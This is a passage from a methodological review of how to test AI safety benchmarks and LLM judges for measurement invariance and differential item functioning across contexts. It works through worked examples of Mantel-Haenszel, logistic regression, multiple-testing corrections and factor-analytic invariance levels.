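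The names of the factors are even less certain, because the factors coincide with the scoring methods. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the refusal group. Both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, were scored by searching for certain strings of words. The truthfulness group, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, used a text-similarity model and a classifier. The third factor may reflect how models handle contextual harm, or partly which models phrase their refusals in words that a string search recognizes. The data can't separate these explanations, but rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would help.

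### Why another study found one dominant factor

Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is mainly one trait because the first eigenvalue in MultiJail, their set of harmful prompts in ten languages, was 7.37 times the second. This may not conflict with the HarmBench audit, because their rule of accepting one trait if the ratio exceeded 3 is lenient. For two equal groups of items whose traits correlate at r, the ratio is roughly (1 + r) / (1 − r), if each item reflects its trait equally well and there is little noise. The correlation of 0.785 between standard and contextual items in HarmBench gives a ratio of 8.3. The same calculation for all three item types, including copyright, gives about 4.4. HarmBench would probably pass the rule too, even though three traits predict its answers better than one.

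The materials also differ, since MultiJail has no copyright category, which was the most distinct part of HarmBench. In XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of only 3.31 and called the case for one trait borderline. Their MultiJail analysis used versions of only 16 base models, and some of the Grok models failed far more often than the rest. A large gap between a few permissive models and the others can produce a strong first factor and obscure finer differences.

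Whether there is one trait therefore depends on the items, the models and how much error the tester can accept. For a DIF analysis, the tester should check whether matching models on more than one trait changes which items are flagged. The tester should repeat the check in each context, because a new context can add a trait. For instance, when a request is inside a long document, refusals might also depend on whether the model detects the request.

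### How a judge can create DIF

An item includes its scoring rule, so a judge that changes its standard in a new context changes the items. Let p be the true rate of safe answers to an item, f the share of unsafe answers that the judge wrongly passes, and g the share of safe answers that it wrongly fails. The rate that the tester sees is

observed pass rate = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the models behave identically in two contexts. The judge fails 5% of safe answers in both, but passes 5% of unsafe answers in one and 25% in the other.

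| True rate of safe answers | Observed when f = 5% | Observed when f = 25% | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 81% | 0.24 logits |
| 20% | 23% | 39% | 0.76 logits |

Both items seem to become easier, and the one that models usually fail shifts by about half a logit more than the other. A differential item functioning (DIF) test could flag this difference. If the judge's leniency instead moved every item by the same number of logits, the shift would look like a change in the models.

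The false-pass rate f acts like the floor in a three-parameter model, since even an AI that never refuses gets some passes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared statistical models with and without a floor on their eight benchmarks, and the floor clearly improved the fit only on HarmBench. They suggest lenient judging as a plausible reason.

### Judges that hardly move

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested whether 13 judges respond to what testers tell them. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were trained specifically to classify unsafe content. The main task was to label user requests as safe or unsafe.

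In one experiment, the judges received a short explanation of a potentially unfamiliar term in the request. The explanations raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, by 0.06 on 194 English requests that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024. They gave no consistent benefit on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, where the judges kept the same verdict more than 70% of the time. An unchanged verdict could still be right, because the explanations never changed the correct label. The judges could apparently interpret most of the regional terms without help.

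The results for changed safety policies are more worrying. Alloula and colleagues gave the judges two new definitions of "unsafe". One made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and the other made even neutral information about a sensitive subject unsafe. On the multilingual requests, these definitions should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Under the ordinary policy, removing the definition barely affected accuracy. The judges seem to have relied mainly on a standard they learned in training.

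Two further tests suggest that the judges had understood the instructions. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" but kept the definitions, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Most judges also had no trouble applying an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and a small Cohere model mislabeled 15% to 45% of the items that were dangerous by ordinary standards.

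This rigidity sometimes helps in a test of invariance. If the right answer should be the same with and without a biography, the judge should ignore the biography. Rigidity is a problem when the scoring rule should change, as when a verified clinician and a distressed teenager ask about the same medicine. A tester may write a careful rule for each case and still have the judge apply one rule to both. Ordinary accuracy checks would not reveal this, because how readily a judge followed new policies had no consistent relation to how well it agreed with human labels.

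### Judges that move a great deal

In the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, the judge, OpenAI's o3, lowered its ratings of the same answers from about 5 to about 3 out of 7 when it saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

These findings are compatible. Kempermann and colleagues told the judge to rate how safe the advice was for a particular user, and the user's profile contained facts directly relevant to that rating. Alloula and colleagues either gave judges background that didn't change the correct label or asked them to abandon familiar standards. A seven-point scale can also show smaller changes than a choice between two labels.

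Two published cases point in different directions on whether o3's lower ratings were correct. In one, a 17-year-old who had recently recovered a healthy weight after anorexia asked for ways to lose weight. The model recommended a calorie deficit and weekly weighing, and mentioned eating disorders only at the end, so the low rating seems right. In the other, a single father with $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the model told him to put the money in savings while his debt cost far more in interest than savings would earn. But the same answer also advised paying off any debt with an interest rate above about 7% or 8%, so an expert might well have rated it higher than the judge did.

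Letting the models see some of the context narrowed the gap but did not close it. When users included five facts about themselves in their questions, the average gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable users fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 for financial advice. For health advice, it was still 1.3–1.4 points. The judge may therefore still need a separate user profile even when the prompt includes information about the user.

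### Choosing a measure of the judge

Educational testing has long had to deal with strict and lenient examiners. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes the standard tool, the many-facet Rasch model, which adds the rater's severity to the usual trait and difficulty:

log odds of passing = θ − b − s

Here s is the judge's severity. To test for invariance, the analyst can let s vary across contexts. With one judge, however, a rise in severity and a fall in the trait have the same effect on the scores. A second judge shows whether the two judges' severities have changed by different amounts, but detecting a change common to both requires human labels.

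Some researchers prefer a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) objects that the coefficient depends partly on which answers the judge scores. If the judge's errors have a variance of 1 and the quality of the answers has a variance of 4, reliability is 0.8. If a cautious model's answers have a quality variance of only 1, the same judge with the same errors has a reliability of 0.5. This objection rules out using the coefficient to compare contexts, because a context that makes nearly every answer a refusal would make the judge look less reliable even if its errors stayed the same. False-pass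 and false-fail rates against human labels are better measures.

An item's answer key can also be wrong in every context. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to match the official answer. They fitted each item twice, once assuming that a very strong model would always match the key and once assuming that it never would. A panel of strong models judged that 95% of the 200 items that most favored the second assumption were mislabeled. Their benchmarks covered knowledge and preferences, but a tester could use the same method to look for refusal items that the most cautious models tend to fail. A wrongly keyed item distorts the scores used for matching, even though it may not show DIF.

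### A procedure for checking the judge

The check should use stored answers, so that nothing about the tested models can change while it runs.

1. Take a sample of answers from each context. Include extra answers that the first judge failed, because false passes and false fails are hard to estimate when one kind of answer is rare.
2. Have two judges from different developers score every answer in the sample, first with only the request and the answer, and then with the context as well. Each answer then has four scores.
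3. Ask people to label the same answers without seeing the judges' scores. Give them whatever information the scoring rule says should matter, and have at least two people label each answer.
4. Calculate each judge's false-pass and false-fail rates separately for each context, weighting the results to undo the extra sampling.

Comparing scores with and without context shows whether the judge uses information it should ignore, and comparing judges shows whether the result depends on the choice of judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how far judges' errors correlate, which matters because two judges that make the same mistakes will agree even when they are wrong.

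Zhang and colleagues carried out much of this procedure by having two other models rescore 9,450 answers that GPT-5.2 had judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored all three tested models more strictly than GPT-5.2 did, and raised GPT-4o mini's failure rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised GPT-4o mini's rate by 1.3 percentage points but lowered those of the Grok and DeepSeek models by about a point each. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been slightly lenient toward a model from its own developer, though three models are too few to be sure.

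The study also compared GPT-5.2 with two human evaluators in each language, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Average kappa was 1 for Arabic, Korean and Swahili and between 0.72 and 0.75 for Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. These differences are hard to interpret because each language had only 30 answers. Native speakers checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers. Evaluators used Google Translate for the other languages, including all three with perfect agreement, and translation may have removed some of the ambiguity that a native speaker would notice.

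Thirty answers are too few to estimate the false-pass rate in a context. If 5% of the answers there are unsafe, a random sample of 30 will contain only one or two unsafe answers. With 100 unsafe answers and a true false-pass rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. The tester needs 100 unsafe answers in each context, and more if the expected difference between contexts is small.

If the judge's error rates differ between contexts, the simplest remedy is to hide the context from the judge or choose another judge, and then score everything again. Where that isn't possible, the tester can correct an average pass rate by rearranging the earlier formula:

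p = (observed pass rate − f) / (1 − f − g)

In the example with f = 25% and g = 5%, an observed rate of 81% corrects to the true value of 80%. This correction is less reliable for single items, because a judge may make more mistakes on some requests than on others. When a DIF test flags an item, people should read the answers from both contexts. Zhang and colleagues found that judges disagreed on 17.7% of the 100 prompt-and-language pairs with the largest shifts, compared with 9.8% of the rest. The judge probably did not cause most of those shifts, but a tester could not tell which ones it did cause without reading the answers.

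## Testing single items for a difference between contexts

Tests for DIF in a single item differ mainly in how they estimate the trait level used to match models and in how many answers they need.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Mantel and Haenszel published their test in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer later adapted it to exam questions. Suppose an item asks for help breaking into a neighbor's house, and a model passes by refusing. The tester has 60 answers without a user biography and 60 with one. For now, each answer comes from a different model. For each answer, the tester counts how many of the other items that model passed in the same context. The tester then sorts the answers into three bands by this count, called the rest score. In this example, each band has 20 answers from each context.

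| Rest score | Refusals without biography | Refusals with biography | AD/N | BC/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| High | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 39 of 60 | 26 of 60 | 9.8 | 3.3 |

In each band, A and B are the passes and fails without the biography, C and D are the passes and fails with it, and N is the total of 40. The common odds ratio is

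α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N) = 9.8 / 3.3 = 2.97

At the same rest score, the odds of refusal are about three times as high without the biography. If the biography had made the models less cautious about everything, their rest scores would have fallen too, and comparing answers at equal rest scores would have removed most of the effect. The ratio therefore measures how much the biography changed answers to this item relative to the others.

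To see whether chance could explain the difference, the tester works out how many refusals to expect if the biography had no effect on the item. In the low band, 12 of the 40 answers were refusals, so 6 should fall in each context. Over all three bands, the expected number without the biography is 32.5, and the actual number is 39. The variance of each band's count is (20 × 20 × passes × fails) / (N²(N − 1)), which adds up to 6.35. The test statistic, with the usual correction of 0.5 for whole numbers, is

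χ² = (|39 − 32.5| − 0.5)² / 6.35 = 5.67

A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.7% of the time.

### How large is a large effect?

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces American admission tests, reports DIF on its own delta scale, where one logit equals 2.35 delta units. The item in the example scores −2.35 × ln(2.97) = −2.56. The minus sign means the item is harder to pass in the second context. *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* gives the ETS categories in logits. DIF is negligible (category A) if it is smaller than 0.43 logits (1 delta unit) or not significant. It is large (category C) if it is at least 0.64 logits (1.5 delta units) and significantly greater than 0.43 logits. Everything else is category B.

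The item's estimate of −2.56 is far beyond the size required for category C, but its standard error is 1.0 delta units. The estimate's magnitude exceeds 1 by only 1.56 standard errors, and the rule requires about 1.64, so the item falls into category B. Zwick's *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (2012) found that the C rule often misses DIF in ordinary exams, even when samples are large. A tester with 60 answers per context would do better to report the estimate and its uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for this item's odds ratio runs from 1.3 to 6.8, so the effect could be minor or very large.

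The opposite mistake is to ignore uncertainty. The DIF function in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026), software for evaluating AI models, flags every item that moves by more than 1 delta unit and applies no significance test. With a standard error of 1.0, it would flag about a third of the items that don't actually differ between contexts. The function also takes the logarithm of the inverted odds ratio, so it would give the example item +2.56 instead of −2.56. Before trusting any package, a tester can feed it an artificial item known to be harder in one context and check the sign of the result.

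The tester should also report the change in percentage points. A shift of 1.09 logits can lower a refusal rate from 50% to 25%, or from 95% to 86%. The second drop is smaller in percentage points, but it may matter more if the request is very dangerous.

### Logistic regression

Bands discard some information, because they treat a model at the top of a band like one at the bottom. Logistic regression uses the score itself:

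log odds of passing = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

S is the matching score, and G is 0 in the first context and 1 in the second. If β₂ differs from zero but β₃ does not, the DIF is uniform. If β₃ differs from zero, the shift depends on the score, so the DIF is non-uniform. The analyst fits the model with S alone, then adds G, then adds their product, and checks whether each step improves the fit more than chance would.

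In the example, with the bands coded −1, 0 and 1, adding G gives β₂ = −1.09, the same shift that the Mantel-Haenszel test found. The fit improves significantly (χ² = 6.9, above the 5% cutoff of 3.84). Adding the product gives β₃ = −0.12 with a standard error of 0.55, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF.

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss a difference that changes direction between bands. Suppose instead that refusals in the three bands are 4, 10 and 16 without the biography, and 8, 10 and 12 with it. The biography doubles refusals among the least cautious models and reduces them by a quarter among the most cautious. These changes cancel, so the common odds ratio is 1. In the regression, β₂ is 0 but β₃ is −0.98, which just reaches significance (χ² = 3.87). Even a change this large is barely detectable with 120 answers, so failing to find non-uniform DIF in a small study is only weak evidence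 that there is none.

### Both tests on chatbots and students

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied both tests to two exams, a 22-question chemistry exam and a 40-question section of a university entrance exam. They compared human test-takers with six chatbots, each of which took each exam 20 times. They counted an item as showing DIF only if the difference was significant and reasonably large. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 entrance exam questions, while logistic regression flagged 10 on each exam.

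To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of 60 human test-takers and repeated both tests 50 times. They concluded that logistic regression was far more stable. This was true on the entrance exam, where it produced no false alarms. But the Mantel-Haenszel test produced false alarms in only about 3% of all tests, below the nominal 5%, and they were scattered over many questions. On the chemistry exam, logistic regression also had a false alarm rate of about 3%, nearly all from three questions.

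Zeinfeld and colleagues point out that those three questions had little correlation with the rest of the exam, and they advise applying the test only to items whose correlation with the rest score is at least 0.20. Their measure of effect size may also have contributed to the instability. They required the group terms to raise McFadden's R² by at least 0.035. That rise is the gain in log-likelihood from adding the group terms, divided by the log-likelihood of a model that uses only the item's overall pass rate. When nearly everyone passes, the denominator is small. With 1,000 answers, a rise of 0.035 corresponds to a χ² of about 49 if the pass rate is 50%, but only about 14 if it is 95%, so chance can produce the rise more easily on an easy item. More than 90% of students had answered each of the three unstable questions correctly. Many safety items are just as easy, because nearly every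 model refuses them, so a shift in logits with its standard error is a safer measure than R².

The study's two tests flagged the same 20 questions, but on all 20 they gave opposite results about whether the chatbots or the humans had the advantage. The Mantel-Haenszel results for chemistry were also in the opposite direction from the raw averages on every flagged question. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this as a disagreement between the methods, but a reversed sign in one calculation would explain it more simply.

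### Tests that compare item parameters

The other main approach estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination with item response theory and compares them between contexts. For Lord's chi-square, the analyst fits the response model separately in each context, puts both sets of estimates on one scale, and calculates

χ² = dᵀ(V₁ + V₂)⁻¹d

Here d contains the differences in the item's discrimination and difficulty, and V₁ and V₂ contain the variances and covariances of the estimates in the two contexts. If the errors in the two parameters are uncorrelated, we can compute the statistic by dividing each difference by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them. Suppose an item's difficulty rises by 0.9 (standard error 0.4) and its discrimination falls by 0.4 (standard error 0.3). The statistic is 5.06 + 1.78 = 6.84, which exceeds the 5% cutoff of 5.99 for two parameters.

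The likelihood-ratio test fits a model to the data from both contexts together, twice, each time holding the parameters of a set of anchor items equal across contexts. The first fit forces the tested item to have the same parameters in both contexts, and the second lets them differ. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is again a χ² statistic. The analyst can free the difficulty first, which tests for uniform DIF, and then the discrimination, which tests for non-uniform DIF.

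Lord's test is quicker than the likelihood-ratio test because it can test every item with two model fits, but it depends on accurate standard errors, which are hard to estimate when a sample is small or an item is very easy. The likelihood-ratio test avoids that problem but requires refitting the model for each item. Both tests require enough respondents to estimate an item's parameters in each context, and their χ² cutoffs assume an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. Many packages for AI benchmarks use priors that pull the estimates toward typical values, in which case the analyst should take the cutoff from simulated data.

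With a few dozen models, logistic regression is usually the better first choice, and the Mantel-Haenszel test is a useful check. Stewart and colleagues used simple tests on HarmBench for this reason. The parameter tests are more attractive when there are a hundred or more models, when models answered different subsets of items, or when the analyst needs the item parameters anyway.

Even a hundred models may be too few to test items for differences in discrimination. Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty in their comparison of translated benchmarks. On the arithmetic problems, the ranking of items by difficulty agreed moderately across languages, with a coefficient of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coefficient for discrimination was 0.19, so they could not find a set of items with stable discrimination to use as anchors.

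The choice of test can also change which items look worst. When Zhang and colleagues ranked about 158 prompts by the amount of DIF across languages, the ranking from Lord's chi-square correlated at only 0.36 with the ranking from logistic regression and 0.24 with the ranking from the Mantel-Haenszel test. They took this as support for their method because all three tests agreed in direction. Correlations this low are weak support for singling out any one prompt, so a tester who plans to drop an item should first check that more than one test flags it.

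### When the same models answer in both contexts

In their usual form, all of these tests assume that the two groups contain different respondents. In a crossed design each model appears in both groups, and pairing its two answers can make the test more sensitive. Suppose the 60 answers in each context come from the same 60 models, and 39 refuse without the biography and 26 with it. McNemar's test uses only the models that changed their answer. If 22 models stopped refusing and 9 started, about what we would expect if a model's two answers were unrelated, χ² is (22 − 9)² / 31 = 5.5. If 14 stopped and only one started, the totals are the same but χ² is (14 − 1)² / 15 = 11.3. An unpaired comparison of the totals would give 5.7 in both cases.

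McNemar's test alone can't distinguish DIF from a general fall in caution. If each model answers every item several times in each context, the tester can separate the two by taking each model's change in log odds on the item and subtracting its average change on the remaining items. Adding half a pass and half a fail to each model's counts for each item in each context keeps the log odds finite when a model always or never refuses. The tester then checks whether these relative changes average zero across models.

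A mixed model does the same job in one step and makes better use of uneven data. As Zhang and colleagues note, the Rasch model is already a mixed model with a random effect for each respondent and each item. For two contexts, a suitable version is

log odds of passing = θₘ + δₘc − (bᵢ + τᵢc) + uₘᵢ + vₘᵢc

The subscript m is the model, i is the item, and c is 0 without the biography and 1 with it. The term θₘ is the model's trait level without the biography, and δₘ is the change in that level with it. The term uₘᵢ accounts for the pairing by allowing a model to be unusually strict or lenient about an item in both contexts. The DIF is τᵢ, the average shift in the item's difficulty, and vₘᵢ lets that shift vary between models. If the analyst leaves out vₘᵢ, the analysis treats 200 answers from each of five models as 1,000 independent observations, and the standard error of τᵢ will be far too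 small for any claim about models in general.

When there are many contexts, an analyst can treat the item shifts as random. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), a dissertation from the University of Washington, did this for five open models and 6,005 prompt configurations, which varied features such as the order and format of the answer options. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, but only a small set of tasks had item-specific shifts in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks.

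Treating related models as independent makes a test flag too many items, whereas ignoring the pairing usually makes it flag too few. The chatbot study clearly has the first problem, because its chatbot answers to each exam came from six chatbots that each took it 20 times. The check for false alarms could not reveal this problem because it replaced the chatbots with separate people.

Resampling by model family deals with this problem more directly. The tester calculates each model's relative change on an item, then reverses the sign of all the changes within a family at once and recalculates the average. If the context has no effect on the item, reversing a family should make no systematic difference, so the tester can compare the actual average with those from every possible pattern of reversals. Five families allow only 32 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or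 about 6%, and no item can be significant at 5%. This applies to the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues, whose 61 configurations come from five families. With ten families, the smallest p-value is about 0.2%. The number of families should limit the p-value in this way if the tester wants to generalize to models from other developers. For a claim about only the models tested, repeated answers from each are enough.

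### Cleaning the matching score

If some items in the matching score have DIF, the match is wrong. Suppose four items in a ten-item test become 1 logit harder in the new context and the other six do not change. The average item becomes 0.4 logits harder. Relative to that average, the six unchanged items appear 0.4 logits easier, and the four changed items appear only 0.6 logits harder.

The usual remedy is purification. The evaluator tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, retests every item with the new score, and repeats until the set of flagged items stops changing. In the example, successful purification would leave only the six sound items in the matching score, and the faulty items would show their full shift of 1 logit.

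Purification helps less when the shifts cancel out. If two items become harder and two become easier by the same amount, the average does not change, and removing all four only makes the score noisier because it uses fewer items. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, simulated 40 conditions and found that purification improved the results when all the DIF ran in one direction and usually made them slightly worse when it was balanced. They recommend purification when the pattern is unknown, because the possible loss is smaller than the possible gain. However, it does not work when most of the items have DIF, because it compares each item with the majority. Requiring items to hold steady in many contexts at once can also leave no items, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tried purification across ten languages.

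Dropping flagged items also throws away information about the trait. The R package *lordif*, which Choi documents in *lordif-package*, keeps them. *Assessing the effect of child's gender on their father–mother perception*, a study of a quality-of-life questionnaire, describes the steps. The program estimates each respondent's trait from all the items and uses that estimate in the regressions in place of a raw score. It then re-estimates the traits, allowing for the DIF it found, and repeats the process until it flags the same items twice in a row. It can also handle graded answers, so a tester whose judge uses a five-point scale does not have to convert the ratings to pass or fail.

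The tester must also decide whether the matching score should include the item under test. Excluding it avoids matching models partly on their answer to that item. But in the one-parameter model, matching on the total score including the item is exactly right, and excluding it creates a little false DIF if the trait differs between the contexts. The effect of this choice is negligible in a test of 400 items but can matter in a test of 10.

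Narrow bands match models more closely but may leave too few answers to compare. Stewart and colleagues split 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands, which left an average of seven OpenAI models and fewer than four Anthropic models per band. A band contributes nothing if it contains only one group or if every model in it gives the same answer, because AD and BC are then both zero. Sparse bands made the Mantel-Haenszel test fail for many prompts in the multilingual study. Using fewer bands, or a continuous score instead of bands, reduces the problem. For comparison, ETS has required at least 200 people in the smaller group and 500 in total when assembling a test.

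A continuous score has its own risk if the two groups' scores barely overlap, because the regression then compares the groups at trait levels where only one of them has data. Zeinfeld and colleagues removed the human test-takers whose scores were outside the range of the chatbots' scores.

### Testing hundreds of items

With 400 sound items and a 5% cutoff, about 20 will look faulty by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a simulation study, concludes that when a test flags only about 5% of items, many of the flags may be false.

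The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For 400 items, 5% becomes 0.0125%, and the required z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) rises from 1.96 to about 3.8. Suppose an item's pass rate is 50% in one context and 70% in the other, with 60 independent answers in each. The difference of 20 points has a standard error of 8.8 points, so z ≈ 2.3. That is significant if the item is the only one tested, but well below the 3.8 required when it is one of 400. If the true rates are 50% and 70%, a study of this size has a 63% chance of detecting the difference at the ordinary cutoff and about a 6% chance after the correction.

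The number of independent answers that gives an 80% chance of detection rises steeply for smaller differences.

| True pass rates | Answers per context, one item | Answers per context, 400 items with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 250 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 1,070 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 | 1,200 |

These figures ignore the gain from pairing and the loss from related models.

A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% × (rank / number of tests). It flags that item and every item with a smaller p-value. If it flags only one of 400 items, the cutoff is the same as Bonferroni's. If it flags 40, the cutoff is 0.5%, or z ≈ 2.8. It would flag the item with z ≈ 2.3 only if about 180 of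 the 400 items had p-values at least as small.

Dhar and colleagues used this method and found significant DIF, relative to English, in an average of 48.3% of the arithmetic items they tested and 31.8% of the knowledge items. The arithmetic figure ranged from 34% to 63% depending on the language, and was highest for Swahili and Telugu. With 48% of items flagged, the cutoff is about 2.4%, hardly stricter than no correction. Only one in twenty flags should be false in principle, but the share may be higher because standard errors of this kind are calculated as if the hundred models were independent, and many small open models derive from the same model. Still, the shifts are too large to be mostly noise. For an item that half of 102 models pass, the difference between two languages has a standard error of at least 0.28 logits, and the average shift on these items was 1.14 logits.

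A third option is to simulate data without DIF and see how large the test statistics become by chance. Stewart and colleagues set their HarmBench cutoff this way. Like Bonferroni's, their cutoff limits the chance of any false alarm across all the items. It also allows for overlap among the tests and for the irregular behavior of small bands, which the standard formulas handle badly. Other researchers set the cutoff item by item. *Interview Administration of PROMIS Depression and Anxiety Short Forms* used 500 simulated datasets and set the cutoff at the effect size that only 1% of results exceeded. That is reasonable for a short questionnaire, but it would produce about four false alarms on a 400-item benchmark. With both methods, the simulation has to resemble the real data. If a sample includes eleven models from one developer, simulating every model's answers independently will make the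 cutoff too low.

The best correction depends on how the tester will use the flags. If people will read the answers to every flagged item, a few false alarms do little harm, and controlling the false discovery rate is sensible. If the tester plans to claim publicly that a particular item is unfair to one developer, a strict cutoff is better.

Requiring a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance filters out trivial shifts in large samples but also excludes some real ones. In simulations with 61 model configurations and ten answers per prompt, Zhang and colleagues flagged a prompt only if Lord's chi-square was significant and the prompt's difficulty had shifted by more than 0.5 logits. When the typical true shift was 0.46 logits, just under that minimum, this rule flagged 32% to 40% of the prompts that had shifted and about 11% of those that had not.

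Choosing fewer tests in advance often helps a small study more than choosing a better correction for multiple testing. A tester who expects a biography to affect ten particular requests needs about 150 answers per context, instead of 250, to detect the difference between 50% and 70%. The tester can also group similar requests, such as those about locks, and test whether the group as a whole shifts relative to the rest. A group test can't identify a single bad item, but it may detect an average shift of half a logit across 20 items when the shift is too small to detect in any one of them.

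## Fitting all contexts in one model and choosing anchor items

A test of a single item relies on the other items to show how much the trait has changed. An analyst can instead fit one model to every item in every context, specifying which parameters stay the same across contexts and which may vary. This makes the assumptions easier to see and lets the analyst estimate the change in the trait and the DIF together. The analyst must still assume which items stay the same.

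### The levels of invariance

Factor analysis suits graded scores, such as a judge's rating of an answer from 1 to 7. In a multi-group factor model, a respondent's score on item i in context k is

xᵢₖ = νᵢₖ + λᵢₖθ + εᵢₖ

The intercept ν is the average score of respondents with θ = 0. The loading λ is how much the score rises for each one-unit rise in the trait, and it corresponds to discrimination in item response theory. The residual ε is the part of the score that the trait doesn't explain. The analyst fits the model repeatedly, each time requiring more of these parameters to be equal across contexts.

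| Level | Equal across contexts | What the analyst can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | The structure of the traits, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How widely the trait varies, and how it relates to other measures |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the variances of the residuals | Raw scores, including their spread |

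Suppose a rating item has a loading of 0.8, and a user biography raises its intercept from 3 to 3.4 without affecting the trait. The average rating rises by 0.4. An analyst who wrongly assumed scalar invariance would attribute this to a rise of 0.5 in the trait, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Thissen explains why the loadings are tested before the intercepts. If an item has different loadings in two contexts, the gap between its expected scores depends on the trait level. The difference between the intercepts is only the gap at θ = 0, which the analyst chose by convention. A test of the intercepts therefore means little until the loadings match.

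According to Thissen, whether the correlations between a benchmark's traits must also match across contexts depends on which scores people will use. If a leaderboard scores refusals of harmful requests and refusals to recite lyrics separately, their correlation can differ between contexts without affecting either score. If it estimates both traits jointly, answers about lyrics also influence the harmful-request score. The correlation is then part of the measurement, and the analyst should test it together with the loadings.

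Some papers call these levels "weak" and "strong" invariance, but usage varies. Meredith used "strong" for equal loadings and intercepts, whereas in 2000 Vandenberg and Lance used it for equal loadings alone.

### Cutoffs for the loss of fit

Each added constraint makes the model fit slightly worse, even if the parameters really are equal, so the analyst has to decide how large a loss of fit to accept. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). CFI compares the model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and equals 1 for a perfect fit. RMSEA measures the misfit per degree of freedom, and lower is better.

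*Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, applies the usual rule that CFI may fall by up to .010 and RMSEA may rise by up to .015 at each step. It also allows SRMR, which measures the typical gap between the observed and predicted correlations, to rise by up to .030 at the metric step and .010 at the scalar step. It notes that researchers have not agreed on the best indices or cutoffs. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale*, with 543 participants, allows CFI to fall by up to .02.

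### Simulated men and women

The choice of cutoff matters in one of the first applications to a language model. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini impersonate British adults of specified ages and genders and fill in four questionnaires, each with 300 or more simulated respondents. The study tested whether each questionnaire worked the same way for the simulated men and women, and obtained these CFI values.

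| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | .827 | about .82 | .640 | .554 |
| Confidence with computers | .954 | .953 | .932 | .931 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | .993 | .995 | .994 | .996 |
| Anxiety about AI | .972 | .970 | .967 | .965 |

On the computer questionnaire, requiring equal loadings barely changed the fit, but requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by .021, more than twice the study's limit of .010 and slightly above the looser limit of .02. A simulated man and a simulated woman with the same overall confidence apparently gave different answers to some items. Cipriani and colleagues still counted invariance as supported and called the scalar fit acceptable. A CFI of .932 is acceptable for a single model, but invariance is judged by the drop in CFI. An analyst cannot safely compare the average confidence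 of the simulated men and women without first finding the items that caused the drop and letting their intercepts differ.

The climate questionnaire failed earlier, at the configural level, where its CFI of .827 was below the study's minimum of .900, so the assumed structure did not describe the answers well. The two AI questionnaires passed at every level, but Cipriani and colleagues had selected their items using the same simulated answers, which may have made the fit look better than it would on new data.

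All the simulated people were also one model, GPT-4o mini, with different instructions. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that treating repeated draws from one model as separate people may be a category error. The results describe how GPT-4o mini plays men and women. They don't show whether other models do the same or how GPT-4o mini treats male and female users.

### A personality test for people and GPT-4

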